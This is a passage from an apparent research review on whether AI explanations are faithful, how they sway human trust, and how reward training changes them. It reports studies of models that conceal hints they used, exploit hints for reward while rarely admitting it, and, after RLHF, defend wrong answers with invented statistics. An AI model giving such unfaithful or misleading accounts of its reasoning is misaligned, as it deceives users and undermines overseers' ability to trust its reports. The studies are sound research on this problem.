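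Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, deliberately varied the faithfulness of explanations, which few researchers have done. They recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable responses, and showed them a system that labelled tweets as offensive or not and highlighted about four words to explain each decision. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, and others saw random words. To check that the two kinds of explanation differed in faithfulness, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers reproduced at least 97% of their original decisions from the influential words, compared with 72% to 77% from the random ones.

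Average trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time was 2.6 with faithful highlighting and 2.2 with random highlighting. For a classifier that was right 97% of the time, average trust was 2.7 with either kind. For one that was almost always wrong, it was 1.9 with faithful highlighting and 2.0 with random highlighting. Unfaithful highlighting therefore lowered reported trust only for the 76% classifier. Participants saw that classifier make three or four errors in 15 tweets and may have been looking for reasons.

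Even this result may have little to do with faithfulness. The unfaithful explanations were random words, which often make no sense as a reason for calling a tweet offensive, so they were also less plausible. Papenmeier and colleagues say future research should test whether users accept explanations that look meaningful but are not faithful, the case that matters most for chatbots.

They also found that explanations can reduce trust in a system. Participants trusted the most accurate classifier more when it gave no explanation (3.0) than when it highlighted the words it had actually used (2.7). The researchers suggest that people expected human-like reasons and saw statistical associations instead. If so, a faithful explanation can lower trust because the real reasons seem odd.

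Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, studied explanations in ordinary prose. In one example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 says it isn't. The researchers define an explanation's precision as the share of such follow-up questions that the model answers as the explanation implies.

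In one experiment, researchers collected four explanations for each question, from two models and two prompting methods, and asked people to rate how plausible each one was. The correlation between plausibility and precision, meaning how well an explanation predicted the model's behaviour, was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Random noise in the ratings can't explain this, because raters agreed with each other to some extent, with a correlation of 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings.

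This result helps to distinguish preferring unfaithful explanations from failing to notice them. The correlation between plausibility and precision should be negative if people preferred misleading explanations, and positive if they could recognise and reward accurate ones. The near-zero correlation is what we would expect if raters were judging something else. However, precision only partly measures faithfulness, and the raters were asked to judge factual correctness and logical coherence, not whether the explanation matched the model's process.

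In a master's thesis at the Finnish university LUT, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Umair Aziz (2026) asked eight people to rate the faithfulness of explanations for 100 hate speech classifications. A language model called BERT made the classifications, and a GPT model wrote most of the explanations. The ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's own measure of faithfulness. Adding scores for how much each word had contributed to BERT's decision raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points out of 5, but raters became no better at recognising the faithful explanations.

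Aziz expected the GPT explanations to score higher for plausibility than for perceived faithfulness, but they did not do so consistently, and the version with word scores showed the reverse. This would make sense if raters cannot separate the two qualities and base both scores on a general impression. The thesis is minor evidence in any case, because its 9,600 ratings come from only eight people and its measure of faithfulness relies on words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label. An explanation that cites those words matches people's reasons, which may differ from BERT's.

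Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran a more direct test in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asking 80 people which of four earlier sentences in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the problems were simple arithmetic and the best performers earned a bonus. People may also overestimate what they have learned from an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made 28 participants much more confident that they could predict GPT-4's answers, but hardly more accurate.

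### What a better experiment would need

To find out whether people prefer unfaithful explanations, researchers would have to vary faithfulness while holding constant everything else readers notice. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of earlier experiments on trust, found that almost none examined the effect of an explanation's fidelity to the model. Many newer studies don't examine it either. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles of explanation and found that preferences depended on the person and the situation. But they used written scenarios, such as a refused loan, so there was no working system for an explanation to be faithful to.

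Experiments that compare faithful and unfaithful explanations need to account for length. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People may therefore seem to prefer faithful explanations when those are longer, and unfaithful ones when those are longer, even if they are only responding to length.

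In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people judged news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The deceptive explanations argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true. The experiment tested deception about the news and did not check whether the honest or deceptive explanations matched GPT-3's process, so it does not show that people prefer unfaithful explanations.

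A cleaner experiment would show people pairs of responses like Chua and Evans's two Hohokam responses, only one of which mentions the professor. The researchers would match the responses in each pair for length, fluency and confidence. They would ask some participants which response they preferred, and others which more accurately described how the model reached its answer.

Such an experiment could not remove every difference between the two responses. One would admit that the model followed a professor's opinion, and some readers would think that a poor reason for an answer. They might choose the response that leaves out the admission, without suspecting that the professor's opinion influenced both. They would then prefer an unfaithful explanation because they could not tell it was unfaithful.

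The evidence so far mostly suggests that people cannot tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Participants overlooked impossible claims about Eurovision songs, their plausibility ratings were unrelated to how well explanations predicted GPT's behaviour, and they did little better than chance at finding the sentences that mattered. None of these experiments shows that people prefer explanations because they are unfaithful, and the headline rankings weakly suggest the opposite. But people do prefer explanations that are coherent and easy to read, so they will favour an unfaithful explanation whenever it reads better than the faithful one.

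## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge AI answers

Other experiments measure what people do after reading an explanation, not how much they say they like or trust it. Participants either decide whether to accept an AI's answer, which may be wrong, or predict how the AI will answer another question.

To tell whether explanations help, we need to know how often people accept right answers (R) and how often they accept wrong ones (W, or overreliance). An explanation that only persuades raises both rates by similar amounts, while an informative one widens the gap, R − W. For example, someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has learned nothing from the explanations, but someone who accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has learned a good deal, despite trusting the system less.

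### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer for themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

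- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's chain of thought
- the answer with a summary of the chain of thought, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

The paper reports R and A, the share of all judgments that were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, so A = (R + 1 − W) / 2, which gives W = 1 + R − 2A. With the chain of thought, for example, W is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or 55.2%.

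| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The paper also directly reports that participants accepted wrong answers 54.2% of the time with the answer alone and 54.0% with the chain of thought. These figures differ from the derived ones by little more than a percentage point.

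Palod and colleagues call chains of thought and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they found that both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Both were persuasive, since acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76% with the chain of thought and to 75% with the one-sided explanation. But "not informative" fits the results less well, because both also widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. The chain of thought hardly changed acceptance of wrong answers, so it widened the gap as much as the two-sided explanation did, and even the one-sided explanation doubled it.

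The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other conditions. The researchers suggest that people with limited knowledge could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other participants some basis for judging the answers.

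The experiment gives some evidence that explanations made people accept more answers, but its sample is too small to show whether they made people better or worse at judging those answers. Each condition produced about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if these were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 14 points, which is larger than both the 5-point rise with the one-sided explanation and the 6-point fall with the two-sided one. For right answers, the rise from 61% to 76% just exceeds the margin of error, but each person supplied four of those judgments, so the true margin is wider. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

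*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a larger experiment, in which 308 people answered difficult trivia questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its responses included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. They produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

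| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

People often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. With sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and of wrong answers by about 9. People followed Theta more often when it gave an explanation, but the explanations did not consistently help them decide when to follow it.

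Adding an explanation also raised participants' ratings of how well the response justified its answer, from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. The share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. A company that tracked user satisfaction would see a large improvement from adding explanations, but it could not tell from the ratings which explanations defended wrong answers.

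In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. An exploratory analysis linked much of this increase to cases where the AI was wrong. People relied on the AI more even though they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

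Marusich and colleagues expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness, but it tapered off when the language was extreme. Their prompt for that version produced exaggerated and manipulative text, which may have put readers off. This is only mildly reassuring, because even the neutral explanations increased reliance, and training on approval would be unlikely to favour a style that readers dislike.

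The type of task may explain why explanations seemed more informative in the exam study. A reader can partly check the steps of a calculation, but a paragraph about a student's study time and absences contains nothing that shows whether the student passed.

### What helps people catch errors

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers as accurately with two-sided explanations as with chains of thought, but they accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong. This is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in medicine. However, the arguments against an answer did not necessarily identify a real mistake. One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. V3's case against this answer listed errors that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of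 ½ or getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but R1 had made neither error. A list like this may make people more cautious without helping them pick out the wrong answers.

Sources did better in the Theta experiment. When there was no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. They let people compare the answer with text that the model had not written, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people gave the correct answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

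Contradictions in the explanations also seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

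People also rated the contradictory explanations lower for how well they justified the answer (5.13 compared with 5.59). The lower ratings were deserved, but a model trained on them could improve its score either by learning to give the right answer or by keeping the wrong answer and leaving out the population figures. Leaving out the figures would remove the clue that helped people notice the error.

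The format of a model's reasoning can affect how easily people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, inserted a single error into some of the solutions, and asked 50 people to look for errors. The most popular format had the model state a plan and then carry it out. People located the error in 57.1% of the altered solutions in this format, compared with 95.5% of those in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the unaltered solutions in the planned format, compared with 7.7% of the unaltered step-by-step ones.

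Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match what helps them verify an answer. The mismatch exists but is smaller than their conclusion suggests. Thirteen people preferred the planned format and 11 preferred plain step-by-step reasoning, which also got the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the difference between the two false-alarm rates may come from only about three people. The difference in how well people located errors is stronger evidence. A developer who chose the format with the most votes would have picked one where people missed many more errors.

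### When people know something the AI does not

People can also use their own knowledge to catch an error, but an explanation may lead them to disregard that knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined who should be hired. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made its recommendations without this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

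Participants made their own decision, saw Gemini's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw a brief version of Gemini's reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version. The researchers had prepared both versions from Gemini's original text.

In the rounds where participants knew the personality rating, their final decisions agreed with Gemini 77.3% of the time without the reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version, and 81.7% with the extensive one. Seeing the reasoning therefore made people defer more often, even when they knew that Gemini lacked the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no significant difference.

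Knowing the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 for those who saw the extensive one. The researchers interpret the smaller gains as evidence that displayed reasoning leads people to use their own knowledge less. This is plausible, but each figure compares the second set of rounds with the first, when Gemini had as much information as the participants and following it was usually wise. Displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first set, which would make the later gain smaller even if final decisions were no worse.

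Faithful explanations can lead to this kind of overreliance too. An explanation that correctly reported how Gemini weighed education and experience would still omit personality fit, because Gemini never had that rating.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. If an explanation describes how a model reaches its answers, it should help people predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen and colleagues (2023) called this counterfactual simulatability. In their study, people read an explanation and decided what answer, if any, it implied for each follow-up question. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, and it averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. The measure can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model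 justify an answer it had not chosen. But chains of thought were no more precise overall than post-hoc explanations, even though a chain of thought can influence the answer.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and plausibility, so they conclude that training on human approval may not make explanations more precise. Their result supports this for modest changes, since picking the more plausible of two explanations would have left precision about the same on average. It gives no sign that approval would make explanations less precise. But they measured the correlation by comparing four ordinary explanations of each question, and it may not hold for a model trained hard to sound plausible.

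Precision also does not show how much the explanation contributed, because people might have predicted the answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared predictions made with and without explanations. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that people could apply to the new question. They sometimes misled people who had first predicted correctly. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

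When language models made the predictions instead, explanations improved their accuracy by about 15 to 30 points on average. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Studies that use a language model as the reader may therefore greatly overstate how much people would learn from explanations.

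In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the reader to predict how three small models would answer questions about short passages. Seeing a model's chain of thought improved these predictions by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations improved them by only 3 to 4.

The researchers also checked whether one model's chain of thought helped to predict other models' answers. Chains of thought by Meta's Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, about three quarters as much. This shared benefit probably comes mostly from information about the passage and the task, which would help to predict any competent model's answers. Only the remaining 6 points or so are specific to Llama. The text behind the shared benefit could still be faithful, since the models may solve such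 problems in similar ways, but the benefit is weak evidence that the text describes Llama's process.

Hong and Roth altered parts of each passage to find the sentence that most influenced a model's answer, then inserted that sentence into a fixed template. The resulting explanations improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but the improvement fell to about 2 points when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as fluent prose. The template explanations were probably more faithful than most in these experiments because they reported an influence that the researchers had measured.

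### From right answers to faithful explanations

Most of these experiments measure whether people can tell if an answer is right, not whether the explanation is faithful. An invented justification that leads someone to accept a right answer therefore scores better than a faithful account that leads them to reject it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* acknowledges that its explanations describe why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it.

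Still, these experiments suggest that an explanation does not have to be faithful to persuade people. V3 wrote its one-sided explanations for answers that R1 had given, and ChatGPT defended whichever answers the researchers assigned to Theta, so neither model could have reported how the answers were produced, except by luck. Both sets of explanations nevertheless raised acceptance, although the evidence for V3's is weak. A company that rewards explanations for winning acceptance or satisfaction will therefore also reward some that have no connection to the process behind the answer.

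Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but 56.5% of the chains of thought, which were the only text R1 had written before answering. Bhambri and colleagues' participants also rated R1's chains of thought lowest on this point.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. But they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the reasoning helpful (56% versus 67%). Finding it helpful may not have caused them to accept the answer, because they were asked about helpfulness after judging the answer and may have called the reasoning helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

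None of these experiments shows whether faithful explanations would reduce overreliance, because none compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same answer. Researchers could do this by showing each of the two Hohokam responses to a different group and counting how many people accept the wrong answer. They would also need cases where the professor is right, because readers who learn of the professor's influence may also reject correct answers more often. If disclosing that influence made users accept fewer answers, a company that measured success by acceptance would count the disclosure as a loss, even when it had helped users avoid a mistake.

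## Experiments on how preference training changes explanations

People's preference for clear, tidy explanations can affect models only through training. Ferreira and colleagues looked for this effect by training two small Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from reward models.

### Training with a reward model

Both tasks included a tempting cue in the prompt and an instruction not to use it. In Math Book, the algebra task, the prompt listed three problems and gave solutions to two of them, one of which was the problem the model had to solve. In BiasQA, the model had to fill a gap with a male or female pronoun, for example in a sentence about a client who had heard a good review of a toolmaker. The cue was the profession, and the instruction was to avoid stereotypes about who does which job. There was no correct pronoun, so the researchers counted how often the model chose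 the stereotypical one.

To measure the cue's effect, the researchers also asked the same questions with the solution replaced by one to an unrelated problem, or the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". A larger Llama model labeled whether each response acknowledged the cue. Its labels matched the researchers' 95% of the time in Math Book but only 79% in BiasQA, where it tended to mark responses as admitting to stereotyping when they did not. Acknowledgment rates in this study are shares of all responses, including those the cue did not change.

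The researchers used two publicly available reward models, one built on Google's Gemma 27B and the other on Llama 8B, and applied each in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model wrote N responses and the reward model picked the one with the highest score, which left the language model unchanged. In direct preference optimization, the language model wrote ten responses to each training question and was then trained to make the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

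The table shows best-of-16 selection for the 8B model, using the Gemma reward model.

| | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledged using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
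| BiasQA: acknowledged a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book results give little evidence that concealment grew. Accuracy rose by 18 points when the solution was available, but it rose by 22 points when the solution was missing, because the reward model was good at picking correct answers. The advantage from having the solution therefore shrank, from 18.8 points to 15.0. Acknowledgments fell by two or three responses out of 254, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs.

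BiasQA gives better evidence. Selection raised the stereotype rate by almost 16 points when the profession was included, but hardly changed it when the profession was left out. The reward model was therefore picking responses that broke the instruction. Acknowledgments also rose, but by less than half as much.

The researchers classified an individual response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only with the cue and the explanation did not acknowledge the cue. In BiasQA, training with the Gemma reward model raised the share of unfaithful responses from 13.7% to 20.8%, while training with the Llama reward model left it almost unchanged at 13.2%. In Math Book, the share rose from 24.8% to 27.2% with Gemma and 25.7% with Llama. When the researchers instead took the majority result of 16 responses per question, the BiasQA figure rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with Gemma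 but fell to 9.8% with Llama. The Math Book figure rose from 27% to 34% with both.

Some of these responses changed by chance. Before training, including the profession in the prompt made at least 13.7% of BiasQA answers become stereotypical, but raised the overall stereotype rate by only 4.8 points. At least 8.9% of answers must therefore have moved away from the stereotype, which suggests a lot of random switching. After training with the Gemma reward model, the profession raised the overall rate by 17.6 points, so chance can explain much less of the 20.8% of answers that became stereotypical. The profession's influence probably grew by more than the rise from 13.7% to 20.8% suggests.

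The share of unfaithful responses, those that follow a cue without acknowledging it, is F × (1 − V). It can rise because the model follows the cue more often (F) or because it acknowledges this less often (V). In Math Book, the first cause fits the results better. With the Gemma reward model, training increased the advantage from having the solution from 18.1 points to 23.9, while acknowledgments rose slightly, from 1.6% to 4.3% of responses. The smaller 3B model changed more. Its share of unfaithful responses, by the majority measure, rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model, and its advantage from the solution more than doubled. Training made these models copy more, and they still rarely acknowledged it, but acknowledgments were so rare before training that the experiment could hardly have detected a fall.

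In BiasQA, training with the Llama reward model reduced acknowledgments from 26.3% to 15.1%. But they fell by about as much when the prompt named no profession, so the model may simply have written less about gender.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues also tried to fix the reward by giving the reward model evidence from outside the response. They asked each question again without the cue, and if the answer changed, they added an admission of using the cue to the original response before scoring it. In Math Book, they added "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

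The simple version of the repair added the confession whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differed. The stricter version added it only when the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer with the cue and a different one without it, so the researchers had to know which answer the cue favoured. The table shows the share of unfaithful responses from the 8B model.

| Task and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Simple repair | Stricter repair |
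|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasQA, Gemma | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| BiasQA, Llama | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Math Book, Gemma | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Math Book, Llama | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |

In BiasQA, both versions of the repair brought the share below its level before training. In Math Book, the stricter version lowered it by about three points and the simple version by one point at most. The pattern was the same in best-of-16 selection with the Gemma reward model. The stricter version removed 71% of the profession's effect in BiasQA and 41% of the solution's effect in Math Book, while the simple version removed 32% and 9%, respectively. Adding the confession to every response had little effect, so the repair worked by giving the reward model information about which responses had depended on the cue.

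The repair probably had less effect in Math Book because the reward model strongly favors correct answers. It scored a correct answer above a wrong one even when the response disclosed using the solutions, so a copied answer could still score higher than an honest mistake. In BiasQA neither pronoun is correct, so disclosure affected the score more.

The repair also penalizes a response for using the cue, whether or not the response discloses it. The researchers added the same confession to responses that already contained one, so disclosure earned no advantage. This training can teach a model to ignore the cue, which reduces unfaithful explanations, but it does little to reward more accurate reports of what influenced the model.

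### When a judge prefers the silent response

Ferreira and colleagues' instructions forbade using the cue, so responses that admitted using it predictably scored lower. To test scoring without that instruction, they had a larger model write responses to 200 Math Book questions, with some responses admitting that they used the solutions. The Gemma reward model scored correct answers highly whether or not they admitted this.

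Chua and Evans found a preference for responses that didn't mention the cue, even without such an instruction. They could not access the reward models behind the systems they tested, so they used GPT-4o instead and told it to give higher ratings to responses that followed the user's instructions. Across many pairs like the two Hohokam responses, excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't mention the cue in 63% to 71% of comparisons, with the lowest rate for Google's Gemini reasoning model and the highest for Qwen's. Some prompts warned the model not to be biased by the cue, but the preference was also strong for cues without a warning, such as the professor's opinion.

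The two results may differ because the responses admit to different things. Looking up a worked solution leads to the right answer and seems reasonable if nobody has forbidden it. Following the professor usually led to a wrong answer, so a judge could penalize that reason without penalizing the disclosure itself.

A preference for shorter responses could have the same effect. Always picking the shorter response would have selected the silent one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Chua and Evans call their evidence indirect, and they did not train any model on GPT-4o's ratings.

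### Rewarding only the answer

If approval makes explanations less faithful, models trained mainly on correct answers should admit more. Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model that shares its base model. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time and V3 only 7%. Other reasoning models also did better than non-reasoning ones, but the rates depended heavily on the cue:

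| Cue | Qwen reasoning | Gemini reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square next to one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model was close to 0%.

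R1 and V3 differ in more than their rewards. Reasoning models often write two to five times as much as non-reasoning models, which gives them more chances to mention a cue. Chua and Evans checked whether the reasoning models were simply mentioning cues at random, and for most cues they were not. DeepSeek also trained a version of Llama 70B to imitate R1's chains of thought, without using reinforcement learning to teach it reasoning. That version acknowledged the professor cue 48% of the time, while the ordinary chat version of Llama 70B almost never did. A model can therefore acquire much of R1's candour by imitation. Outcome-based training may have helped by producing a long, exploratory style of reasoning, and the absence of human approval from the reward may have mattered less.

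A better comparison follows one model through outcome-based training, as Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young describes the resulting gains in faithfulness as modest before they levelled off. Among finished models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. When models were trained in settings where they learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. No human judge scored those explanations, so human approval cannot be the only reason models fail to mention the hints they use.

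Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar early rise in two small models trained with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Their main measure multiplies how often another model, reading the chain of thought, correctly detects a cue's influence by how often it correctly finds none. If both rates are 80%, the score is 0.64. Because the rates are multiplied, a model can't score well by claiming that every cue influenced it.

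The scores are averages over the two models, and each early gain is the difference between the starting score and the best score in the first 300 training steps. Training on maths raised the score by 0.11, but by step 800 it had fallen 0.04 from that peak. Training on science raised it by only 0.06, with no further gain. Training on instructions with constraints to satisfy gave the largest early gain, 0.17, and a mixture of all the data gave 0.15 early and another 0.09 later. The early gains are probably slightly too high, because each uses the best of several measurements.

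Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make the reasoning more transparent. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the written reasoning. A model can therefore become more likely to mention a professor without its reasoning better reflecting how it reached the answer.

Other tests are less favourable to outcome-based training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often declined as reinforcement learning went on in models that process images as well as text. *FaithRL* (2026) scored individual reasoning steps and found no meaningful improvement with standard outcome-based methods. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites work by Jia and Mu in which training for reasoning made answers less likely to follow an error that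 researchers had inserted into the chain of thought. This may improve accuracy, since the model can recover from a bad step, but it also means that the written steps have less influence on the answer.

### Acknowledgment rates in 2026

More recently, Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Size explained very little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

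Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for R1, almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possibly an updated version of R1, so it does not show that faithfulness has improved a great deal since Anthropic's study. Young did not test the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

The rates for different cues count against the simplest version of the approval argument, which predicts that models will be least likely to mention influences that people disapprove of. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time and a hint about the automatic grader 77.7% of the time. They acknowledged an expert's opinion only 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. However, the leaked-key prompt told models to use the information, so they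 may have treated mentioning it as part of the task.

Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words linked to each cue. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the cues in their final answers. That would fit the approval argument, since users and raters normally see the final answer. But the prompt told models to select exactly one option, and a reply that only names an option can't mention what influenced the choice. The keyword search also counts any mention of a cue, even in a sentence that rejects it.

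### More convincing, but not more correct

Wen and colleagues tested RLHF with human evaluators. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, based either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. In a second task, another small model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed its two simplest tests.

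Training raised the share of responses that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model, 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The evaluators had short time limits, but they did not put less effort into judging the trained models' work.

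One question was about what would happen if funding moved to open-access journals. Before training, the model supported the wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers' savings. After training, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models also contradicted themselves less often and wrote programs that were harder to read.

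Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models did not see the stories at all. Training could therefore only teach the model to make its answers sound right.

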